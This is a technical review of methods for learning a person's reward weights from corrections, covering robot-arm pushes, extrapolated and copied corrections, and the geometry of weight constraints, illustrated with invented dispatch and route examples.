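In the web study, 15 people steered simulated robots with the arrow keys. The sequence reading was the most accurate both with one robot and with a team of two. With one robot, the final reading was nearly as accurate, because users could steer the robot almost perfectly and the last trajectory reflected all their priorities. With two robots that had to stay in formation, the final reading was much less accurate than the sequence reading. Users could correct only one robot at a time, so the final trajectory had flaws even when they did their best.

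In the study with the real arms, nine people each completed five episodes, and there were three candidate weightings. The sequence reading identified the right one 82.2% of the time, the final reading 53.3% and the independent reading 31.1%, about the same as guessing. The independent reading sometimes gave the right weights a high probability at first, then a lower one as more corrections arrived.

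These percentages correspond to 37, 24 and 14 of 45 episodes. If Li and colleagues' spreads are standard deviations across participants, the 95% intervals are roughly 65–99%, 43–64% and 10–52%. The order of the three methods is therefore probably right, but the size of the gaps is uncertain. The short list is a more serious limitation, because telling three distinct weightings apart is much easier than estimating on a continuous scale how much someone cares about the bag's shape. Participants also had instructions to behave much as the formula assumes, and a user at home would have no such instructions.

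### Why the independent reading misleads

Another invented example shows the problem. A user pushes the left arm, which moves the bag one unit towards the goal and deforms it by one unit. They then push the right arm, which moves the bag another unit and restores its shape. They could have done nothing at either step, or pushed the left arm twice, which would have made the same progress but deformed the bag by two units. One possible user values a unit of progress at 1 and a unit of deformation at −2, while another cares only about progress. With β = 1 and no cost of effort, the two observed pushes have the following probabilities.

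| How the learner scores the pushes | User who cares about the bag | User who cares only about progress |
|---|---|---|
| Each push by its immediate result | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Both pushes as one sequence | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Each push by its Q-value | 0.68 | 0.37 |

Scoring by immediate results favours the wrong user, because to anyone who cares about the bag the first push looks worse than doing nothing. Scoring the whole sequence corrects this, since the first push makes the second one possible. (The table normalises over all possible sequences. Li and colleagues' shortcut of dividing by the best one would give both users a score of 1, which avoids the wrong answer without finding the right one.)

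Q-values also correct the error, even though they score one action at a time, because the first push's Q-value includes the benefit of the repair that follows. The independent reading scores each push as if it were the user's last. The grocery-bag study is therefore strong evidence against scoring actions by their immediate results, but much weaker evidence against learning from a single proposed action. Kraske and colleagues' method uses Q-values, so it avoids this mistake as long as the planner accounts for what the user can do next.

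One action is still weak evidence here. When actions are scored by Q-value, the first push has a probability of 0.73 for the user who cares about the bag and 0.88 for the one who doesn't. Only the second push shows that the bag's shape matters.

### Corrections in later research

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) treats demonstrations, corrections and preferences as deliberate improvements on the robot's behaviour. Its algorithm generates slightly altered versions of the user's trajectory and trains the reward to rank the original above them.

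The steps before a correction can also be informative. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) predicted when people would intervene from the robot's motion up to that point. The timing of a correction helped a learner guess the user's goal from the first moments of the correction, but added little to a precise estimate once the correction was complete.

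*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm. To infer where the user wanted the arm to go, the learner compared the user's trajectory with the plan it replaced, either by averaging over each trajectory or by matching the two at 30 points. Measured by a divergence that is zero for a perfect answer, the error was 0.70 with averaging and 0.07 with matching. A learner that ignored the correction, and assumed only that the robot's behaviour had been getting steadily worse until the user stepped in, reached 0.16. Longer behaviour was thus much more useful when the learner compared it point by point than when it reduced each trajectory to an average.

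That result depended on a neural network. With a simple weighted sum of the features, matching step by step gave an error of 1.57, so using more steps did not make up for a model that was too simple. The study also inferred a goal's location rather than the weights of competing objectives, and it did not use the results to control a robot.

Single corrective actions can be very noisy. *Q-OIL* (2026) recorded eight people experienced in remote robot control as they supervised three simulated tasks. The human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. A learner has to combine many actions when each is this unreliable. A dispatcher who has time to think about one assignment may be more reliable than someone steering an arm from moment to moment.

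### Inferring what a person has overlooked

Ongoing behaviour can also be the basis for an explanation. *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning* (Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes, 2019) introduced RARE, a system for people who work alongside a robot. It assumes that a person plans sensibly but may not know about some parts of the reward. In one example, one corner of a grid is worth 10 and another is worth 100, so someone who heads for the 10 probably doesn't know about the 100.

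RARE predicts how a person would act for each combination of reward parts they might know, and compares these predictions with the person's actions so far. It then simulates what would happen if the person learnt about one more part. The robot tells the person about the part that would improve the outcome most, if the benefit justifies an interruption.

RARE gives each part of the reward either its full weight or none, so it can identify an objective the user has forgotten but not one the user merely values less. It also assumes that the system's reward is correct, so it would correct a dispatcher who cared less about site 1 even if the dispatcher had good reason to. The repair problem's five features would require 32 combinations, and each additional feature doubles the number. Tabrez and colleagues acknowledge that this quickly becomes unworkable.

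Their printed formula also works poorly for longer behaviour. It scores each combination by exp(P), where P is the probability of the person's actions so far, and divides by the sum of these scores. The probability of a long trajectory is usually tiny under every combination, so all the scores are close to 1. If two combinations give the behaviour probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0001, the formula assigns them 50.2% and 49.8%. Using the probabilities directly would give 99% and 1%, and would match the accompanying description of the score as proportional to the likelihood.

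Tabrez and colleagues tested RARE with 26 people who played a colour version of Sudoku with a robot. The robot could interrupt after a player picked up a block but before they placed it. When it warned only that the move would lead to failure, 8 of 10 games ended early because of an invalid move. When it also named the rule the move would break, 2 of 10 did. Several players in the first group wrote that they hadn't trusted a warning without a reason. The difference is unlikely to be chance, and it supports giving reasons. But the robot used the same inference system with both groups, so the study doesn't test whether several actions reveal a person's misunderstanding better than one.

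### Goals beyond the recorded steps

A short record may end before the behaviour produces its benefit. Steinhardt and Evans, in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention students who work every night to do well in a test. A learner that observes only a few of those evenings might conclude that the students enjoy studying. Most available data has this problem, because online services record many people briefly and capture only part of what each person does. A log may include months of someone reading course notes but not the exam or the internship that followed.

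*Data for IRL*, a summary of research on the data needed for value learning, gives a small example in which part of a path is consistent with a reward in any of six places. In a similar case from the taxi study, a driver heads west, and Ziebart and colleagues' model nearly rules out three eastern destinations but distinguishes between two western ones mainly by how often drivers go to each.

Longer recordings help, but they make the inference more sensitive to errors in the model. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A learner that infers that the person likes boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A learner that infers the right goal but is slightly wrong about how the tasks lead to it may do worse. An algorithm that scores explanations only by how many actions they predict can therefore select the wrong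 one.

Extra steps also fail to help if the features leave out something essential. In another example from *Data for IRL*, a person fetches a key from one corner and uses it to open a chest in another. If no feature records who has the key, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward along the way. A later version of the method, maximum causal entropy, handles this case much better, though not missing features in general.

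The argument from hidden goals is weaker in the repair problem, because the designer already knows the five objectives and needs only their weights. It matters more when the user has an aim that isn't on the list, such as keeping a promise to a customer. Almost any single proposed action will then fit some set of weights, but a longer trajectory may fit none of them well, so the designer can at least tell that something is missing.

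### How many steps to match

Learning from several steps requires choosing both the number of recorded steps and the planning horizon, which is how far ahead the learner assumes the person looks. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that a horizon shorter than the person's own often works better than one that matches it. With a long horizon, a great many policies are optimal under some reward, so a reward can easily fit a few observations by accident.

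They prove a bound on how much worse the learned policy can be than the expert's. For a learner that has m observed actions and uses a discount factor γ below the true value γ₀, the loss is at most

2R/(1 − γ)² · √(ln(|S| |Π_γ| / δ) / 2m) + (γ₀ − γ)R / ((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)).

R is the largest possible reward, |S| is the number of states, |Π_γ| is the number of policies that can be optimal at γ, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The first term is the error from limited data, which grows with the horizon. The second term is the error from looking less far ahead than the expert does.

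The bound gives the direction of each effect but is too loose for choosing a horizon. If γ₀ is 0.99 and γ is 0.9, the second term alone is 90R, and the largest possible loss is 100R. In experiments on four types of grid task with a true discount factor of 0.99, the discount factor that worked best was below 0.99 for every amount of data. It was fairly high when data was very scarce, fell with a moderate amount and then rose again. Choosing the horizon by testing on a held-back fifth of the data worked almost as well as choosing it with full knowledge of the expert's policy. Xu and colleagues counted the states in which the learned policy and the expert disagreed, so the experiments don't show that a shorter horizon gives better estimates of the weights.

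Most recent evidence on the number of recorded steps comes from a different kind of input, in which people pick the better of two segments of behaviour. *SP3O* (2026) analyses how long each segment should be when the total number of steps is fixed. One-step segments leave a constant error, because the person judging them doesn't fully know what each action will lead to. Longer segments reduce that error but leave fewer comparisons to average over, so the best length is somewhere in between.

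The way the learner scores a segment also matters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites earlier evidence that people's judgements of short segments do not match the sum of the segments' rewards. Regret, which measures how far behaviour falls short of the best available, predicts those judgements better. The independent reading of the grocery-bag corrections has a similar weakness because it ignores what the user can still do afterwards. Comparing full trajectories avoids the mismatch but makes it harder to tell which steps led to the judgement.

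Experiments mostly favour longer segments, up to a point. *LEMUR* (2026), which learns about several objectives at once, still worked when segments were cut from 50 steps to one, but longer segments gave better results. It used 300 queries whatever the segment length, so longer segments also showed people far more behaviour. In *PAWS* (2026), updating a robot's policy from whole segments preserved the expert's ranking of behaviour better than updating from single steps. The rank correlations were 0.22 for segments and 0.05 for single steps, both low given that 1 is perfect agreement. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) measures how well a reward function agrees with people's preferences in a driving game. Segments of 500 steps gave results comparable to those from full trajectories of 2,040 to 12,407 steps.

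In the repair problem, one step is a whole round of assignments, so none of these lengths carries over directly. The time an action takes to have its effect is a better guide. A late-repair penalty arises only once a fault has lasted three time steps, so a learner that added up rewards over one or two steps could miss the penalty the dispatcher was trying to avoid.

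## The case for extending one correction over time

A user who pushes a robot arm away from a laptop usually wants the arm to stay clear of the laptop for the rest of the task, not just swerve briefly. A system can therefore ask for one correction and infer what it implies about other time steps. The risk is that most of the trajectory the system learns from comes from the designer's assumptions rather than from the user.

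In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) developed this idea for robot arms that work next to people. They treat a person's push on the arm as evidence about that person's reward weights. Most such arms treat a push as a disturbance. They give way while the person pushes and then return to the original plan, so the person has to keep pushing.

The method starts with a Boltzmann-rational user, who favours pushes with high Q-values. But calculating Q-values for an arm with seven joints takes far longer than a push does, so the method replaces the Q-value of the push with the total reward of a complete trajectory. This requires guessing which trajectory the user had in mind.

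### How a push bends the plan

Let ξ be the robot's planned trajectory, written as a list of positions. The trajectory that the user is assumed to want is

ξ′ = ξ + μA⁻¹u.

Here u contains the force of the push at the current time step and zeros elsewhere, and μ sets how far a given force moves the arm. The matrix A⁻¹ spreads the push over the other time steps. Losey and colleagues choose A so that ξ′ changes the arm's velocities as little as possible overall while keeping the start and end fixed. For example, if the plan has five points between the start and the end, and a push moves the middle one by 3 cm, its two neighbours move by 2 cm and the outer two by 1 cm.

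This step is purely geometric, so the bend does not depend on the user's weights or on any obstacles the new trajectory might meet.

### From feature totals to weights

The next step is to score the bent trajectory. Losey and colleagues assume that its probability rises exponentially with its total reward, less a charge for departing from the robot's plan. They approximate the sum over all possible trajectories, add a prior centred on the robot's starting weights, and look for the most probable weights. The result is a simple rule:

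w_new = w_old + α(f(ξ′) − f(ξ)),

where f lists a trajectory's feature totals and α is the learning rate. If the bent trajectory keeps the cup closer to the table, the weight on closeness to the table goes up. The robot then replans the rest of the task with the new weights.

The same rule applies to the invented two-site repair example, in which the system wants to send both workers to site 1, but the dispatcher splits them and later favours site 1. The dispatcher's choice changes the feature totals by −75 at site 1 and +50 at site 2. With α = 1/325, the weights move from (1, 1) to about (0.77, 1.15). Of all the weights at which the two actions tie, these are the closest to the system's original weights in straight-line distance. With a smaller α, the system would still prefer its own action. With α = 0.01, the weights become (0.25, 1.5), so site 1 counts for a sixth as much as site 2.

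The size of the change therefore depends heavily on a number the designer picks. This matters less with a robot arm, because the user can see the new motion and push again if it is wrong. A dispatcher who makes one proposal and moves on doesn't check the result in this way.

In one simulation, learning the weights took fewer corrections and less effort than simply following the bent trajectory. A robot carried coffee over a laptop that the simulated user wanted it to avoid. The robot that updated its weights followed the user's preferred trajectory after four corrections. A robot that only bent its plan needed more because each bend fixed only part of the motion.

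In another simulation, Losey and colleagues measured how much the approximations worsen the rule's performance by comparing it with a slower method that keeps a probability for each possible weight. When the simulated user's behaviour matched the model's assumptions, normalised regret was 0.62 with the rule and 0.55 with the slower method. The test had only one unknown weight, and the slower method allowed only two values for it, so the difference could be larger in a realistic problem.

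### Why one version changes a single weight

Pushing a cup towards the table can also tilt it. The rule above would then also change the weight on the cup's angle, as if the tilt were deliberate. Losey and colleagues therefore tested a second version, which assumes that each push is meant to change only one feature. It updates only the weight of the feature whose total changed most. The user can still change other weights with later pushes.

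In the repair example, this version would change only site 1's weight, because 75 is larger than 50. As with the smallest L1 change, the choice of weight depends on how the designer scales the features. Losey and colleagues reduce this dependence by normalising the features.

The case for changing only one weight is also weaker when a dispatcher makes the correction. A tilted cup may be an accident, but moving a worker from site 1 to site 2 necessarily affects both sites. The dispatcher may have had either site in mind, or the balance between them.

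In a simulation, the restriction helped when the user made mistakes. The simulated user wanted the cup closer to the table but tended to pull it towards their own body by accident. They had to correct the robot during an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated every weight, and 3.56 when it updated only one. With a simulated user who made no mistakes, the two versions behaved identically.

### What the user studies found

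In the first of two studies, ten people pushed a robot arm to correct how it carried a cup. Depending on the task, the arm had to keep the cup upright, carry it lower or avoid a laptop. Participants used less force and spent less time pushing when the arm learnt from them than when it returned to its plan, and its motion was closer to what they had been asked to teach. On a seven-point scale, their average rating of how well the robot understood them was 5.10 with learning and 1.70 without. They didn't find the learning robot more predictable, and one said that "sometimes it would seem to fall into another mode". Each task had only one unknown weight, so the study shows that learning from pushes is better than ignoring them, but doesn't test whether the robot can tell one objective from another.

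The second study tested the two versions of the rule with twelve people. In one task, only the weight on the cup's height was wrong, while in the other, the weight on its angle was wrong too.

When both weights were wrong, updating one at a time gave final weights closer to the intended ones than updating both together. When only the height weight was wrong, updating one at a time did better on the cup's angle but worse on its height. A likely reason is that some pushes changed the angle more than the height, and the rule discards the height information from those pushes.

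In both tasks, the one-weight version made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants felt less need to undo what the robot had learnt. The two versions did not differ significantly in how long or how hard people pushed. Participants knew which version they were using, so they may have adapted by correcting one thing at a time.

The researchers chose the correct weights in both studies and showed participants the motion to aim for. The robots had two or three features, all easy to understand. Losey and colleagues also treated separate pushes as independent evidence, an assumption that Li and colleagues later dropped in the grocery-bag study.

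### How far to spread a correction

The idea of bending the whole plan predates the 2021 paper. Zhang and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Extrapolated Corrections*, studied a user who picks one point on a planned trajectory and moves the arm to where it should be at that moment. Some earlier research had assumed that only this point should change, which would make a smooth motion jerk out to the new position and back. Zhang and Dragan instead look for the trajectory that passes through the new point and is otherwise as close as possible to the old one. The result depends on how they measure closeness:

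- With ordinary straight-line distance, only the corrected point moves.
- With a distance based on velocities, the change tapers off evenly towards the start and the end, as in the 2021 method.
- With a bell-shaped curve, the designer can choose how widely the change spreads.

In simulated scenes with few objects, spreading a correction widely led to better behaviour. In cluttered scenes, spreading it narrowly worked better, because a wide bend also moves the arm relative to other objects, and the learner then changes its weights for objects that the user wasn't thinking about.

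Zhang and Dragan also ran a study in which 26 students taught a robot arm to keep a cup low, over the table and away from a laptop. Spreading corrections by velocity gave better results than changing one point, clearly in one of two scenes and only marginally in the other. Participants said the bent trajectory was closer to what they had in mind. Those who chose where to make the correction got better results than those told to correct the point with the largest error, so users may not need much guidance on where to correct.

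Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, point out that dragging an arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table's edge, lengthens its trajectory and changes its posture. Spreading the correction over time does not show which of these features prompted it, because all the added points come from the same drag.

Their alternative is to keep the robot's motion fixed and let the person move objects until that motion is acceptable. Only the moved object can then explain the edit. In one test scene, a cup stood beside the laptop, but only the laptop mattered. None of their models could learn this from arm corrections, but one could learn it from edits to the scene. The researchers generated the corrections and edits themselves and have not yet tested the method with users. The equivalent with a dispatcher would be to keep the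 assignment and change the situation, for example by asking whether both workers should still go to site 1 if the customer at site 2 had been waiting longer.

Zhang and Dragan conclude by suggesting that a learner could use the Q-value of the corrected action instead of guessing the intended trajectory, although they expected this to require a lot of computation. The repair-dispatch method of Kraske and colleagues does this for a problem with only 16 actions. It suits that problem better than bending a trajectory would, since there is no intermediate action between assigning a worker to site 1 and assigning them to site 2.

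With Q-values, the planner also recomputes the later steps for each set of candidate weights, whereas a bent trajectory is the same for all of them. Bending the trajectory is most useful when a planner is too slow and the user probably wants motion similar to the original.

### Copying a correction onto predicted states

In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) extend corrections by copying them. In their driving task, a person watches a simulated car learn to drive. Every second, the screen shows where the car would go if it repeated its current action for ten time steps. If the predicted route leads to a crash, the person takes over with a gamepad.

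At each step of the takeover, the program records that the person's action was better than the one the car would have taken. It then copies this comparison to the next L states that the car would have reached without the correction. Every copy uses the same two actions, because nobody has asked the person what they would do in those later states.

When a person corrects the car before it reaches danger, the car gets no examples of how to act in dangerous states. The copied comparisons supply some of these examples.

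For each comparison, training minimises

−log σ(κ[log π(a_person | s) − log π(a_car | s)]),

where π is the car's policy, κ is a constant and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the policy makes the person's action more likely relative to the car's. A second term trains the policy to imitate what the person actually did.

This method learns a policy without estimating reward weights, so users cannot use it to see which objective they value differently from the system, and it provides no weights for replanning when conditions change. Its results are evidence about extending corrections in general, but only indirect evidence about learning weights from extended corrections.

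### The three errors in the bound

Cai and colleagues prove a bound on how much worse the learned policy can be than the person's:

J(person) − J(car) = O(√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist).

J is the expected total reward of a policy, and the O means that the bound leaves out constant factors. The three errors are as follows:

- **δ_dist** is the difference between the states the car visits when driving alone and the states in the set of comparisons.
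- **δ_pref** is the labelling error: how far the copied pairs of actions differ from those the person and the car would really have chosen in each state.
- **ε** is the optimisation error, which measures how much worse the learned policy fits the comparisons than the person's own policy does.

A larger L adds more of the states the car is heading for, including risky ones, so δ_dist should fall. But the labelling error grows with L, because the person is less likely to choose the same action in states further ahead. For example, steering left may be right when a parked car is some distance ahead, but a moment later the person might have to brake instead.

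The bound explains the trade-off but doesn't contain L, so it doesn't show which value of L is best. The full version also has a term that remains even if all three errors are zero. Reducing κ makes that term smaller but magnifies the labelling and optimisation errors.

### Driving and manipulation results

Cai and colleagues tested the method with five people in the driving task. To run more tests, they also used trained policies in place of people, for driving and for two simulated robot-arm tasks: wiping a whiteboard and fitting a metal ring over a cylinder. The table compares their method with proxy value propagation, the most successful earlier method in each test.

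| Task and source of corrections | Success with copying | Success with proxy value propagation | Success of the person or policy giving corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, people | 76% (2,900 corrected steps) | 46% (4,900) | 95% |
| Driving, trained policy | 80% (1,200) | 56% (2,500) | 83% |
| Wiping, trained policy | 80% (200) | 58% (2,300) | 84% |
| Ring fitting, trained policy | 51% (48,000) | 35% (49,000) | 60% |

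Copying improved success in every test. It greatly reduced the number of corrected steps in wiping but barely reduced it in ring fitting. The driving session with a person took about 12 minutes.

Further driving tests with a trained policy show that the copied comparisons matter. The full method reached 81% success, which fell to 42% without them. Success was lower still, at 36%, when the car simply imitated the person's action in the predicted states. The copies therefore helped only when used as comparisons, as evidence that the person's action was better than continuing as before.

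In the driving task, the best horizon was only four time steps, or 0.4 seconds. Success rose as the horizon L increased from 2 to 4 and eventually fell with longer horizons. In the repair problem, one step is a whole round of assignments. A worker sent to site 2 will probably have fixed the fault by the next round, so sending them again would be pointless.

Copying would be even riskier in a method that estimates weights. Suppose a designer copies the dispatcher's split onto four later rounds, then treats the result as five separate choices with the same Q-values. In the earlier example with three candidate weightings, one split gave a 61% probability that the dispatcher hardly cares about site 1. Counting that split five times raises the probability to 95%, although the dispatcher has provided no new information. A real second step in which they favoured site 1 would have reduced the probability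 to 24%.

Users may also correct a robot by following a different strategy from the one it was using. *Q-OIL* gives the example of grasping an object from the left when the robot has learnt to grasp it from the right. Copying such a correction forward would mix the two strategies. *Q-OIL* instead gives its bonus for human corrections only at the steps where the human was in control. Otherwise, the bonus would also reward the robot's earlier actions, which made the human step in.

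### Using the motion before and after a correction

A learner can use the motion already recorded around a correction instead of inventing steps. For each correction, Wang and Fitzgerald had recordings of the robot's motion before the person stepped in, the trajectory along which the person then moved the arm, and the plan that trajectory replaced.

The data came from an earlier study, in which the arm put shaped blocks into matching holes. Wang and colleagues explain that the arm sometimes aimed slightly off target or at the wrong hole. Participants believed it was learning from them, but it followed waypoints set in advance. Of the 3,585 corrections in that study, Wang and Fitzgerald used only those made in the first 90% of the planned motion, because later ones left too little motion to compare.

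Their learner checks which of many possible target locations would best explain the correction. A value function scores the arm's motion at each moment from features such as the arm's distance from a possible target and whether it is moving straight towards that target. Wang and Fitzgerald tried both a weighted sum of these features and a neural network.

They compared the corrected trajectory with the plan, either on average or point by point. They also tried two methods that use only the motion before the correction. One assumes that this motion got steadily worse, and the other assumes that it improved to a peak and then got worse.

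The table shows the error in the inferred target, measured by KL divergence. For scale, spreading the probability evenly over the search area would give an error of about 2.8.

| Comparison | Weighted sum | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected and planned motion, averaged | 1.704 | 0.703 |
| Corrected and planned motion, point by point | 1.574 | 0.073 |
| Earlier motion, steadily getting worse | 2.095 | 0.159 |
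| Earlier motion, peaking and then getting worse | 2.570 | 0.239 |

Comparing point by point cut the error by about 90% with the neural network but only 8% with the weighted sum, where the 95% confidence intervals overlap. The earlier motion also helped the neural network far more than the weighted sum. In these tests, the choice of value function mattered more than the choice of comparison.

### What this implies for linear weights

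When the value function is a weighted sum, a trajectory's average value depends only on its average features. Comparing trajectories point by point keeps the detail that averaging loses, but the same weights then have to rank the corrected motion higher at every point, which may be impossible. For example, a person might lift the arm away from a hole to clear an obstacle, then lower it into place. No fixed weight on distance from the hole would favour both movements, but a neural network can make the value of being close depend on the other features.

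This limits what the methods of Losey and colleagues and of Zhang and Dragan can gain from a longer trajectory. These methods use linear weights and reduce each correction to one list of differences in feature totals. With three features, the list has three numbers, whether the bend covers five time steps or five hundred. Spreading the correction over more time steps changes those numbers, sometimes for the better, but does not add a separate piece of evidence for each step.

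A designer could respond by using a neural network, but would then lose the readable weights. Wang and Fitzgerald also trained their network on corrections for which they knew the true target. A designer trying to learn one dispatcher's weights may not have a collection of other dispatchers whose weights are already known.

The poor results for linear weights may not carry over to the repair problem either. Those results came from features such as direction and smoothness, which people may weigh against each other differently from moment to moment. Late-repair penalties and wages are both costs, so adding them up is a reasonable starting point.

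### What came before the correction

The motion before a correction was most useful for predicting when the correction would come. A learner that assumed the motion had been getting steadily worse was off by 0.94 seconds on average. The error was 1.12 seconds for the learner that compared average motion after the intervention and 1.18 seconds for the one that compared it point by point. When Wang and Fitzgerald shuffled the order of the value scores, predictions became less accurate for five of their six models, so the order carried information that the scores alone did not.

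Comparing each moment only with the next worked better than ranking every earlier moment above every later one. A correction seems to show that things had recently got worse, but not to give a complete ranking of what came before. A model that combined the motion before and after the correction did well on both tasks, although it was not significantly better than the best single source on either. It worked about as well for people whose corrections were not in its training data, which suggests that the patterns are not specific to individuals.

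*Q-OIL* provides independent support from eight participants. Their interventions differed from the moments when they didn't intervene in that progress over the preceding steps had stalled or reversed. The robot's action at a given moment was about equally good in both cases.

The assignments a dispatcher has already approved are the equivalent of earlier motion. A dispatcher who objects at step 5 has approved the earlier assignments, and each approval is some evidence that the system's choice was acceptable under their weights. Using these approvals requires no extra work from the user and no guess about what they would do next. They are weaker evidence than a proposed action, though, because a dispatcher may approve an assignment without considering the alternatives.

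## How much ambiguity each kind of evidence leaves

In an invented example, a robot chooses between routes that differ in travel time and mud. Less of each is better, so the best route has the lowest weighted total. The robot's weights are (1, 0.4), so a unit of mud counts 0.4 times as much as a unit of time. The robot doesn't know the user's true weights, which are (1, 2). Route A has 2 units of time and 3 of mud, and route B has 3 units of time and 1 of mud. The robot's totals are 3.2 for A and 3.4 for B, so it picks A. The user's totals are 8 and 5, so the user proposes B.

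If the weight on time is fixed at 1 and m is the weight on mud, B is at least as good as A when 3 + m ≤ 2 + 3m, which means m ≥ 0.5. The proposal shows only that m is in this range, since users with m = 0.6 and m = 50 would both have made it. The smallest-change method raises m only until the two routes tie, which gives weights of (1, 0.5). This moves m in the right direction, but only to a quarter of its true value.

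Suppose the next choice is between a route that takes 2 units of time and crosses 1 unit of mud, written (2, 1), and a route of (1, 2). With the mistaken weights of (1, 0.5), the robot would take the muddier route, and the user would correct it again. The user's third choice is (1, 2) over (4, 1).

| User's choice (time, mud) | Limit on m | Probability at the user's weights (1, 2) | Probability at the robot's weights (1, 0.4) | Evidence so far for the user's weights |
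|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) over (2, 3) | at least 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 2.1 to 1 |
| (2, 1) over (1, 2) | at least 1 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 4.4 to 1 |
| (1, 2) over (4, 1) | at most 3 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 3.4 to 1 |

If the user always picks the best route, the three choices put m between 1 and 3. Only the ratio between the weights matters, so each possible user corresponds to a direction between "only time counts" and "only mud counts". The first choice leaves 70% of those directions possible, and all three leave 30%. The second choice makes the first redundant, since any m above 1 is also above 0.5. If the user had chosen B over A three times, the second and third choices would not have narrowed the range further.

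The last three columns assume a Boltzmann-rational user with β = 1. The third choice lowers the evidence for the true weights because it is even more likely under the robot's weights. The chosen route is better by 2.6 under the robot's weights, (1, 0.4), but by only 1 under the true weights, (1, 2). The choice is still useful because it counts against weights that are too high. After two choices, weights of (1, 4) fit better than the true weights, by 1.4 to 1. After the third, the true weights fit better, by 2 to 1, and the value of m that best fits all three choices is about 2.2.

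The strength of the evidence against one rival set of weights is therefore a poor measure of how much ambiguity is left. Choosing B over A three times would have favoured the true weights over the robot's by 9.5 to 1, much more than the three different choices did. But it would have set no upper limit on m, and the best fit would have been an infinite weight on mud.

A robot that learns only from disagreements would also have missed the upper limit, which it could have learned only from the user's approval. At (1, 0.4), the robot itself would have picked (1, 2) over (4, 1), leaving the user nothing to correct.

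### Each comparison as a cut

If the actions after the first stay fixed, every option has a single list of feature totals F. Preferring one option to another then requires

w · (F_chosen − F_rejected) ≥ 0.

The weights that satisfy this lie on one side of a line through the origin when there are two features, and on one side of a plane through the origin when there are three. Each comparison therefore rules out half of all possible weights. The share can be larger or smaller if the designer already knows something about the weights, such as that none is negative. In the route example, the first choice removed 30% of the possible weight directions.

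After several comparisons, the consistent weights are those in the region where all the halves overlap. This region is a cone, because multiplying consistent weights by a positive number leaves them consistent. It is also convex, so the average of any two consistent sets of weights is consistent too. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* relies on this geometry. Its method collects preferences one at a time, shrinks the region with each one, and returns all the weights that remain. The geometry makes sense only for linear rewards, which the paper gives as a further reason for using a weighted sum.

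A single cut leaves more freedom in the weights as the number of features grows. With two features, the only unknown is the ratio between their weights. With five, as in the repair problem, a designer can change the weights in four independent ways without changing the gap between the two options.

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, use the same geometry to infer what a language model learnt from human feedback. They focus on "failures", the comparisons that the current reward ranks wrongly or scores as nearly equal. They require the preferred option to score higher by a margin in each one, and prove that this always shrinks the consistent set.

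The proof shows less than it seems to, because requiring a margin on a comparison the learner has already used removes small weights but no ratio except the exact tie, unless something else limits the size of the weights. For example, if B has to beat A by at least 1, weights of (1, 0.6) fail because B wins by only 0.2, but weights of (5, 3) pass and describe the same preferences. Patel and colleagues do penalise large weights in the part of the model that learns from failures, so the margin can still matter in practice. In the route example, the robot's weights correctly predicted the only choice that set an upper limit, so a focus on failures can also miss that kind of evidence.

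Different kinds of input place different numbers of constraints on the reward weights. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, compared four kinds in a small grid world with two features. A comparison between two trajectories gives one constraint. Stopping the robot early also gives one, as does a correction, which implies that the corrected trajectory is better than the robot's. A demonstration gives many, because the demonstrated action must be better than every alternative at every state. When each kind was tested with five inputs, demonstrations left the smallest set of consistent weights.

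The order changed with unlimited input. Comparisons left the smallest set, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops. A demonstration shows only which trajectory is best, while comparisons can also rank two bad trajectories. Larian and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons always leave a strictly smaller set than unlimited corrections, but their proof requires more than one starting state. Corrections compare trajectories with the same start, so comparisons and corrections give the same information if every trajectory starts in the same place.

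Under the constraint that Kraske and colleagues use, a proposed action makes one cut in the set of possible reward weights. If the designer instead assumes that the proposed action is better than every alternative, it makes as many cuts as one step of a demonstration. This assumption leaves less ambiguity, but it is wrong whenever the user suggests an improvement without looking for the best action.

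### When the next step is unknown

The result is different when the later actions depend on the weights. Suppose that a second robot weighs time and mud equally and stays on a main road with (time, mud) totals of (2, 2). The user tells it to leave the road. The side track then forks into a quick, muddy path with totals of (1, 4) and a slow, clean one with totals of (4, 1).

A user who plans to take the muddy path prefers the turn if m is at most 0.5, and one who plans to take the clean path prefers it if m is at least 2. The set of weights consistent with the turn therefore has a gap and is not convex. For example, weights of (1, 0.4) and (1, 3) are both consistent with the turn, but their average, (1, 1.7), is not.

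The smallest-change method gives no good answer in this case. The robot starts with a weight of 1 on both mud and time, and halving either weight makes the turn as good as the main road. Both changes are the same size, so random errors in the planner's estimates could determine whether the robot tells the user "you seem to care less about mud" or the opposite.

The user's next action resolves this. If they take the clean path, m must be at least 2, and the other piece disappears.

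In general, the consistent set after one proposed action is a union of convex cones, one for each plan the user might follow afterwards. Each cone contains the weights under which that plan is at least as good as every plan available to the system after its own action. Some cones may be empty, and some may overlap. Each further action the user takes rules out the plans that don't contain it.

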